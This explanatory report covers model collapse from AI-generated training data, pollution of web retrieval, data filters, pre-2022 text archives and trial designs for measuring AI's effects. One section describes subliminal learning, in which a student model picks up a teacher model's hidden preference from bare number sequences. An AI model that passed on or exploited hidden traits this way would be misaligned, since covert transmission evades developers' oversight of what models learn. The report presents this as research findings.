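Making a quarter of the training reports real prevented nearly 99% of the increase in perplexity but did not preserve variety. The model trained on 25% real data used only 43 different words in its reports, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained on none, whereas the first model had used several thousand. A hospital that monitored only perplexity would have thought the problem was almost solved. He et al. recommend that at least 50–75% of the data be real.

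Two doctors in the study also corrected 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They rewrote 57% of the text from the first model, which was trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The 57% figure suggests that the models were weak to begin with, so the study is better evidence of the direction of change than of how well the products hospitals use perform.

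### Retrieval collapse

AI-generated web pages can affect a chatbot even if nobody retrains it, because many chatbots search the web and base their answers on what they find. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, use "retrieval collapse" for a two-stage decline in which AI-generated pages first crowd out other sources in search results, which then allows poor or misleading material into the results.

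The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then added up to 20 AI-written pages per question, until AI had written two-thirds of the pool. In one version, a cheap model combined the original pages into articles designed to rank well. In the other, it wrote attractive articles and replaced the facts with plausible errors. Two systems, BM25 (a standard word-matching formula) and a language model, chose the top ten pages for each question. A chatbot then answered from those pages.

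| AI pages added | Ranking system | AI share of top ten | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 81% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Search-optimised | Language model | 80% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

If the systems had chosen at random, about 3.3 of the top ten pages would have been originals, but only about two were when the pool included search-optimised pages. Accuracy held up because the AI articles drew on the originals and were correct more often (67% against 52%), perhaps because each one combined several pages.

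The danger is that the answers rely on fewer independent sources. Eight articles that rewrite the same few pages look like eight sources in agreement, and if the originals contain an error, all eight may repeat it. Yu and colleagues didn't test this. Their AI articles never drew on other AI articles, so the loop didn't run long enough to show a decline. Their "original" pages were whatever Google returned, so some may have been AI-written.

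### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model trained on another model's output can pick up more than that model's facts and style. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student then named the same animal as its favourite unusually often. This effect is called subliminal learning.

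Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on narrow conditions. LoRA is a method of further training that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights alone and adjusting a small add-on. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of medium size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

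According to Xie and Hu, Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. Hidden traits are unlikely to spread far through the open web, because its text comes from many models and developers train all of a new model's weights. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related one. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a training service whose methods are not public, so it may occur outside the conditions that Nief and colleagues identified.

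A model can pick up an earlier model's visible habits directly from the text it is trained on. Thomas and colleagues found that four phrases typical of chatbots became much more common after 2022 in two widely used training collections, and a model trained to predict that text learns to predict the phrases too. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style of later ones in this way, but they measured web pages, not the models trained on them.

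### Filters and the writing they discard

The obvious defence is to remove AI text before training. Suppose AI wrote 24% of the pages in a collection, and a detector flags 90% of those pages but also 5% of the human ones. Deleting every flagged page would lose some human writing but cut the AI share to about 3%. If error rises with the square of the AI share, the remaining AI text would cause less than a fiftieth of the original error.

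That trade-off is good if false alarms fall evenly on all kinds of human writing. But a detector with a low average false-alarm rate could still flag half of the pages in one dialect, and the developer would lose half of the training text in that dialect. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that compares a batch of text with a reference sample from before generative AI. A threshold set to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, which is naturally repetitive. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of clean text from each field brought false alarms back to about 5%. The test was very small and used mostly artificial documents. A developer would also need a clean sample for every kind of writing worth keeping, and an old sample would miss later changes in how people write.

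Myakala and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting too much data. They hid eight made-up facts in a small collection that was 70% synthetic, removed the most suspicious parts, and trained a model on the rest. The model recalled nearly all the facts until they removed 75% of the collection. At that point they were deleting the facts themselves, and recall fell to 75% in one version and 63% in the other.

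Most developers filter training data for quality, not for whether AI wrote it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter for educational value. Hugging Face had Llama 3 score about 460,000 pages, trained a smaller model to predict the scores, and used it to remove the 92% of its collection that scored too low. Training on the remainder raised a model's scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 33% to 37% on one and from 46% to 57% on the other. But models trained on the unfiltered collection were better at predicting tweets in African American English and posts on Reddit, an ability the two tests don't measure.

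The filter did not keep AI text out either. Thomas and colleagues saw signs of AI text rise sharply after ChatGPT's release in two collections, one of which was the filtered set. This is unsurprising because chatbots write clear, explanatory prose, and the filter's standard came from a chatbot.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that website owners use to feed junk to AI companies' crawlers. Filters for program code let through 93.6% of the code from one such tool, although about two-thirds of the audited samples had defects. Filters that check surface features of text can therefore miss machine-made errors, and they can also discard sound but unusual human writing.

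### Labels, checks and a fixed human share

Developers would have to guess less if text carried a record of its origin. He and colleagues want hospitals to permanently label AI-written passages and to require a clinician's approval before such text reaches patients. A hospital can enforce this because it controls its own records, but on the open web, labelling depends on whoever publishes the text cooperating. Xie and Hu describe watermarks, which are patterns that a model leaves in its output so that developers can recognise that output and remove it. Watermarks can't identify text from models that don't use them.

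Checking synthetic data for correctness works well where a computer can do it, as with programs and proofs. It is much harder for a biography or a medical history. Checking also only removes errors, so a collection of AI-written medical cases could be accurate in every detail and still contain no rare diseases.

To protect rare material, developers can choose which human text to keep. He and colleagues tried this with 25% real data. They kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the least typical real reports, which is nearly the opposite of deleting whatever looks odd. The resulting model used 93 different words, compared with 43 when the data was mixed at random, but this was still far below the several thousand in the first model's reports.

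Keeping a fixed share of human data also has limits. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* compares this approach with accumulating data for models that must first select relevant variables, such as which of thousands of genes to study. A fixed share of real labels kept the selection partly tied to the truth, but with a fixed sample size, the selection did not become more precise over time. Accumulating data could make it more precise, unless the synthetic labels had already reversed the ranking of relevant and irrelevant variables.

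To maintain a fixed share of human text, developers also need to know which text people wrote. For text written since 2022, they have to rely on labels or detectors, or pay people to write under supervision.

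## Archives, rollouts and holdouts that can still supply a baseline

Text from before ChatGPT needs no label or detector if someone kept a copy and can prove its date. People who collect such text often compare it to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Nuclear tests left traces of radioactive material such as cobalt-60 in the atmosphere, and steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so later steel was slightly radioactive. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, some of which came from German warships scuttled at Scapa Flow in Scotland after the First World War.

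John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, borrowed the name for a website that catalogues text, images and code from before AI-generated material became common. Its entries include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, and the code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020.

New steel is now clean enough for most uses. Extra background radiation from human activity peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, began to fall in 1963, when governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, and was down to 0.005 by 2008. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the share of AI text on the web to fall. Old text also resembles current human writing less every year, whereas old steel still does the same job as clean new steel. Unlike steel, text can be copied without being used up, so its scarcity depends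 mostly on who holds copies and whom they allow to read them.

### Archives that stopped, and archives with gaps

The wordfreq dataset records how often people used each word in many languages, and stops in 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, its developer, rspeer, doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since then. The open web was one of wordfreq's main sources, and now contains enough AI text to skew the counts.

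Contamination was only one of rspeer's reasons for stopping wordfreq, so even a perfect detector of AI text would not bring it back. X doesn't offer its raw feed of posts, and Reddit now sells archives that it used to give away. rspeer also didn't want to do anything that people could confuse with collecting text for generative AI.

Archives of current material also have gaps. According to *Wayback Machine Director*, *The New York Times* has blocked the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, from archiving its site. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, calls the block "collateral damage" in the conflict between AI companies and publishers. He says a senior researcher at the newspaper told him they used the Wayback Machine all the time. If the block stays, later researchers will lack an independent record of how the newspaper's writing changed as AI spread.

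An independent archive's record of when it saved a page is better evidence of the text's age than the date on the page, because a website's owner can rewrite the page and leave the old date on it. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that date stamps are too easy to change to reliably separate text from before and after 2022.

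The Internet Archive also plans to ask chatbots topical questions every day and store the answers. Researchers in 2035 who want to know how much of a 2026 newspaper came from AI will need samples of what chatbots wrote in 2026, and companies will have withdrawn most of those models by then. The stored answers will only partly meet this need, because much AI text on the web consists of edits to human drafts.

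### What old text can and cannot show

Archives are most useful when the text only needs to have been written by humans. Researchers can calibrate AI-text detectors on old web pages, and developers can keep old text in their training data to limit the errors that build up when models train on other models' output. Even these uses become less reliable as human writing style changes.

Measuring AI's effect on language is harder. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish between machine-generated wording that transforms a field's language and wording that reproduces what people would have written anyway. Suppose chatbots take over writing refund letters and use the same phrases as often as clerks did. A comparison of old and new letters would show no change, even if machines now write nearly all of them. Only a record of how each letter was written would reveal the switch. Comparing new text with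 an archive can therefore miss AI writing, and it can also count unrelated changes as effects of AI.

The same limits apply to records of behaviour. A log from 2019 shows how long programmers took with the software, training and deadlines they had then, so it can't be used to determine how long today's programmers would take on today's projects without AI.

### Who may use the old data

If clean text is scarce, the firms that hold it have an advantage. Burden and colleagues, who include lawyers and AI researchers, argue that companies that gathered data before 2022 can train on text that is almost certainly human, while newcomers must use later, contaminated data. Providers of email, messaging, spell-checking and photo storage are especially well placed because they hold large private collections that nobody else can gather now. Established chatbot companies can also ask millions of users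 which of two answers they prefer. To get that feedback, a newcomer needs a product good enough to attract users, which it may not be able to build without the feedback.

European competition law might help newcomers get access to data, but not easily. Regulators can act against contracts that stop a data holder from licensing its data to others. When a dominant company buys a start-up, they can require the buyer to open its datasets as a condition of the merger. Most disputes would fall under neither rule and depend on the ban on abusing a dominant position. A newcomer would have to prove that the holder dominates the relevant market and is hindering access without justification. The holder could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy.

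Burden and colleagues call these requirements very hard to meet, and note that AI start-ups seldom plan their business around long lawsuits against large technology companies. Germany introduced a rule for such data claims in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. It is also unclear what a successful claimant would get. A court might order the holder to provide a copy of the data, or only to let the claimant train a model on it where it is stored.

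The article therefore suggests a new international scheme. Holders of large uncontaminated collections would have to give access to anyone with a demonstrable need, for reasonable compensation. A trusted body could keep the data and collect a royalty whenever a developer trained on it, with low or no fees for non-commercial research. The royalty resembles the arrangement in existing treaties under which companies that profit from a country's genetic resources share the benefits. Large platforms that offer AI services would also have to let competitors offer theirs to the same users.

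The case for compulsion depends on how much harm contaminated data does. Burden and colleagues describe model collapse as a decline into "increasingly useless or undesirable output". This happens in closed loops but has not happened to developers who keep old data and filter new data. Burden and colleagues concede that the size of the problem is uncertain, but they argue for precaution because contamination will be harder to reverse later.

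Newcomers can also download much of the old public web for free from Common Crawl, as Hugging Face did. The incumbents' advantage therefore lies mainly in private data. Compulsory sharing is hardest to defend there, because people who sent emails in 2015 didn't agree to let strangers train on them. The advantage also shrinks with time, because models trained on old text get worse at predicting current text. Researchers who study language have a stronger claim to access than rival developers. They could learn a great deal from a modest sample of dated public posts, which exposes far less about people than an archive of private messages.

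### Phased access and the Copilot trial

A company launching a new tool often can't supply everyone at once. If it randomly chooses who gets the tool first, the people still waiting form a control group, and nobody has to persuade them to give anything up.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such a shortage to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Three of its four authors worked for Microsoft. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, and 66 large firms agreed to hand out at least 50 of theirs at random and keep the groups with and without licences separate for six months. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 and covered 7,137 workers. Microsoft's software recorded how long they spent on email, documents and meetings.

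Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7 hours before the trial. Time in meetings didn't detectably change. People with a licence used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, and many seldom used it. Dillon and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of regular use, defined as use in at least half of the weeks, and got a saving of 3.6 hours a week. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 shows that a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. The 3.6-hour estimate is too high if people who used Copilot less often, for example in a third of the weeks, also saved time, because this method attributes the whole saving to the extra regular users.

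The control group wasn't free of AI. Some of its members obtained Copilot licences anyway, which the estimate for regular use takes into account. Workers in both groups could also use other tools, such as ChatGPT, which had been public for nearly a year when the trial began, but the study didn't measure how many did. It therefore estimated the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already used. If some controls drafted their emails with ChatGPT while people with a licence drafted theirs with Copilot, the trial partly compared one AI product with another.

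The shortage that made the trial possible also limited what it could show about whole firms. For the median worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot, which usually meant one person. Dillon and colleagues suggest that meetings stayed the same because people can change how they handle their own email but have to agree with others on how to run a meeting. The effects were not significantly different for workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of colleagues had access on average. A firm where everyone has Copilot may work quite differently.

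One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thinks researchers underuse phased launches, since companies often have to introduce products in stages anyway. The order doesn't have to be random if it depends on something unrelated to the users' work, such as which region gets enough computing capacity first. But starting with the keenest customers biases the comparison. Either way, the control group disappears when the last users get access.

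### Random access and voluntary use at Alibaba

In an encouragement design, researchers randomise who may use a tool and let those people decide how much to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, in January and February 2024. The company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer-service agents chosen at random from 5,940, all with less than a year's experience. During each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

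On an average day, agents with access used suggestions in 28.7% of their chats, and 17.9% of these agents never used any. The effect of having access was therefore very different from the effect of using the suggestions.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of going from no use to use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's issue | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
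| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customers returning with the same issue within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The effect of access is the relevant estimate for a manager who plans to switch the assistant on and let staff decide whether to use it. The effect of use applies to agents who used the assistant because they had access, so it doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba made everyone use it. The estimated effect of use on the time to identify an issue ranged from 17% in the lowest-rated fifth of agents to 46% in the middle fifth, and the highest-rated agents used the assistant least.

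To estimate the effect of using the assistant, Ni and colleagues had to assume that access to it affected agents only through use. They counted an agent as using a suggestion only if the agent sent it or copied it for editing. An agent who read a suggestion, learned what was wrong and typed a fresh reply counted as a non-user, which would make the effect of use look too large. They found no significant effect of access on agents who never used the assistant. That is reassuring, although agents who never used a suggestion may also never have read one.

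This control group wasn't free of AI either. Every customer had talked to a chatbot before reaching a person, and an algorithm had matched customers with agents, so the trial measured what generative AI added to a partly automated service. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, so the baseline lasted four weeks.

### Bans and outages

When a government or a technical fault cuts off AI, researchers can compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Researchers could compare the change in programmers' output in Italy with the change in Spain. Italians could not decline to take part. Their colleagues and competitors also lost ChatGPT, so the comparison would include spillovers within Italy that cancel out in an ordinary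 trial.

A ban doesn't return a country to the time before AI, because people have got used to having it. Italy's four-week ban was also too short for employers to hire more staff or for schools to change what they teach. It came only four months after ChatGPT's release, and a similar ban today would interrupt much stronger habits. Some people would get round it with software that hides their location, which would make the measured effect too small.

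Outages are more frequent but usually last only hours, so people can postpone work until they end. Suppose programmers finish ten small jobs an hour with AI and could finish eight without it. During a three-hour outage, they put off half of the jobs they could have done by hand, so they finish only four an hour. A researcher who measured only those three hours would report that losing AI cut output by 60%, when the true figure is 20%. Measuring the whole week's output would include the postponed jobs, but the effect of a three-hour outage is hard to detect in a week's figures. If people switch to a rival chatbot instead, the outage understates AI's effect, because it shows only how much better the first chatbot was.

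### Projected trends and synthetic controls

Researchers without a comparison group can project from the years before AI, as they do when they count words that appear more often than expected. In principle, this gives AI's total effect on a whole population, including spillovers.

A projection gets less certain every year, even if the old trend was perfectly straight. Suppose researchers fit a straight line to n yearly figures that scatter independently around the trend with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the line h years after the last figure is

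σ × √[1/n + 12 × (h + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1))]

| Years used to fit the line | Error in 2023 | Error in 2026 | Error in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 1.0σ | 1.9σ | 3.8σ |
| 2013–2022 | 0.7σ | 1.0σ | 1.6σ |

With five years of data, the error nearly doubles between 2023 and 2026 and doubles again by 2032. Ten years of data make the trend line steadier, but researchers must then assume that whatever drove the trend in 2013 would still have been at work in 2032. The formula also leaves out the risk that the trend would have changed direction without AI, which earlier data cannot rule out.

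A weighted mix of comparison cases, like the synthetic controls for podcast words, accounts for later shocks such as a recession, but it works only if AI does not affect the comparison cases. If AI raises output by 10% in the industry under study and by 4% in the industries in the mix, researchers will find an effect of about 6%. They could find plenty of unaffected industries in early 2023, but fewer remain each year.

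### Taking AI away from regular users

Where nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can recruit regular users and take it away from a random half of them, as METR has suggested doing for a month with some survey respondents. Such a trial estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), which is what AI now adds for people who already use it regularly.

The measured loss depends on how long people go without AI. Someone who has used AI for a year might score 70 on a test with it and 54 without it, a loss of 16 points. If practice raises the unaided score to 58 after eight weeks without AI, the loss is 12. Testing people every week would show how much of their skill returns, but some of them may never have learned it.

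People who agree to give up AI for a month are probably those who need it least. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each person for the smallest payment they would accept, then drawing a price at random. Anyone who asked for less than that price would receive it and give up AI. People would gain nothing by exaggerating, and among those who named the same amount, chance alone would decide who went without AI. Researchers could then check whether people who ask for more money also lose more without AI. If so, the study's overall estimate would be too low for people who asked for more than it could pay.

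Participants also know whether they have AI. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that researchers usually can't hide this, as they would hide the treatment in a drug trial, and that participants' expectations can therefore affect the results. People who are sure that work without AI will go badly may try less hard. Researchers can keep the graders from knowing who had AI, but that removes only the graders' bias.

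### AI-off groups inside products

A company can also keep a small random group of users without an AI feature after everyone else has it, much as a health service can hold back risk scores. If Alibaba had kept 5% of the 5,940 agents, or 297 people, without the assistant, the margin of error over any four weeks would have been about 2.3 times as wide as in the trial. But Alibaba could have continued the comparison for years, long enough to show whether agents with the assistant learned the job faster or came to depend on it. It could also have added new recruits to the group at random, so that the group still included people who had never used the assistant.

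A holdout group measures the effect of one company's feature, not of AI in general, because people without the feature can still use another company's chatbot. They may also switch to a rival product, leaving in the group those who miss the feature least.

The version without AI may get worse too. If designers arrange the menus around the AI feature and stop maintaining the old search box, people in the AI-off group have a poorer product than users had before the feature existed, and the comparison overstates AI's benefits. Outside researchers may never learn this, because the company runs the experiment and decides what to publish.

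### New models against old ones

A comparison of two models, such as METR's pilot, works only if the older model still behaves as it did before. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that while a team was still designing its study, the model was updated and began to refuse many more requests, and the team lost access to the earlier version. In a three-month study, an unnoticed update could give people who joined in the first month a different treatment from those who joined in the third.

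The experts propose, among other things, that providers label each version, keep it fixed while a study runs, and let researchers use stored versions in a secure setting. Like an archive of old text, a stored model would be useful to later researchers because its date is known and nobody has changed it since.

Comparisons between successive models can hide a large total change. Suppose each of five new models lets people work 1.1 times as fast as the one before, and a separate trial compares each model with its predecessor. If each trial has a margin of error of 15%, most or all of the trials will probably show no significant difference, even though the five models together have made people 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times as fast. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating.

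Researchers can estimate the total effect by multiplying the results of separate trials. In this example, the combined estimate has a range of about 1.2 to 2.2, which rules out no effect, although no single trial did. But multiplying misses anything that changes between trials. Suppose a job takes 20 hours without AI and 10 hours with model A. A year later, users have had more practice and finish in 8 hours with model A and 6.4 hours with model B. The speed-ups measured in the two trials are 2 and 1.25, which multiply to 2.5. The true speed-up, from 20 hours to 6.4, is about 3.1. The product is lower because users got faster with model A between the trials.

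The same thing can happen to language. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that a steady uptake of machine-generated wording can add up even if each step is too small to notice. If a fixed set of phrases that chatbots favour replaced 3% of the phrases in circulation each year, about 26% would have changed after ten years.

To notice such changes, researchers have to keep one comparison fixed. Every few years, they could repeat the same task with a small group that has no AI, or with a stored copy of the oldest model, and report the result beside the comparison with the latest rival. The group without AI is harder to recruit, but comparing against a stored model can't reveal the effects the first models had already had.

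### Whether "no AI" is still the right comparison

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with ordinary web search, 15% can do it with AI models already on the market, and 18% can do it with a new model. The new model adds 3 percentage points over existing models, and AI as a whole adds 13 over web search.

A developer deciding whether to release the new model can argue that only the 3 points matter, because people would still have the other models if it were held back. Paskov and colleagues give this view some support, warning that as openly available models improve and everyday software includes more AI, comparisons with an old baseline can stop reflecting realistic conditions.

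Critics of a moving baseline can reply that the public has to live with all 13 points, which may have built up through releases that each looked small. The developer's argument also assumes that existing models will stay available. That is a safe assumption for models anyone can download, but a company can restrict or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers.

The better comparison depends on the decision. For a single release, current tools are the right baseline as long as nobody can withdraw them. For a law that covers all developers, a comparison with no AI is more informative, since the law could affect all 13 points. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to stockpile mainly needs to know that 18% of novices can now succeed, which it can measure without a baseline. In an exam room or on a hospital ward, going without AI is still an option, so a comparison with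 no AI is as practical as before.

Results can still be misread even with the right baseline. Another of the experts complained that people don't distinguish between how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform after a few years of practice with a newly released model. A short trial measures only today's performance, whatever its control group uses.

A trial could measure both differences at once if one group used no AI, one used current models and one used the new model. It would need more participants, and some of them would have to agree to work without AI.

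| Design | Estimand | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive from before 2022 | Change since the archive's date, from all causes | The dates are correct and the text is human | Can't show what people would write or do today without AI |
| Phased access | Effect of getting a tool sooner, on top of other AI in use | The order of access is unrelated to people's work | The control group disappears when everyone has access |
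| Random access, voluntary use | Effect of access, and effect of use on people who use the tool because they have access | Access matters only through use | Says little about people who would use the tool only if forced to |
| Ban or outage | Short-term effect of losing AI | Affected and unaffected people would otherwise have changed alike | Workarounds and postponed work distort the result |
| Projection or synthetic control | Total effect on a population | The old trend or the comparison cases show the path without AI | Uncertainty grows, and AI reaches the comparison cases |
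| Random withdrawal | What regular users lose without AI | People who agree to take part resemble those who refuse | Doesn't recreate people who never used AI |
| AI-off group in a product | Long-term effect of one company's feature | People without the feature don't replace it with other AI | The version without AI may get worse, and the company controls the results |
| New model against old | Advantage of the new model | The old model hasn't changed | Can hide a large cumulative effect |
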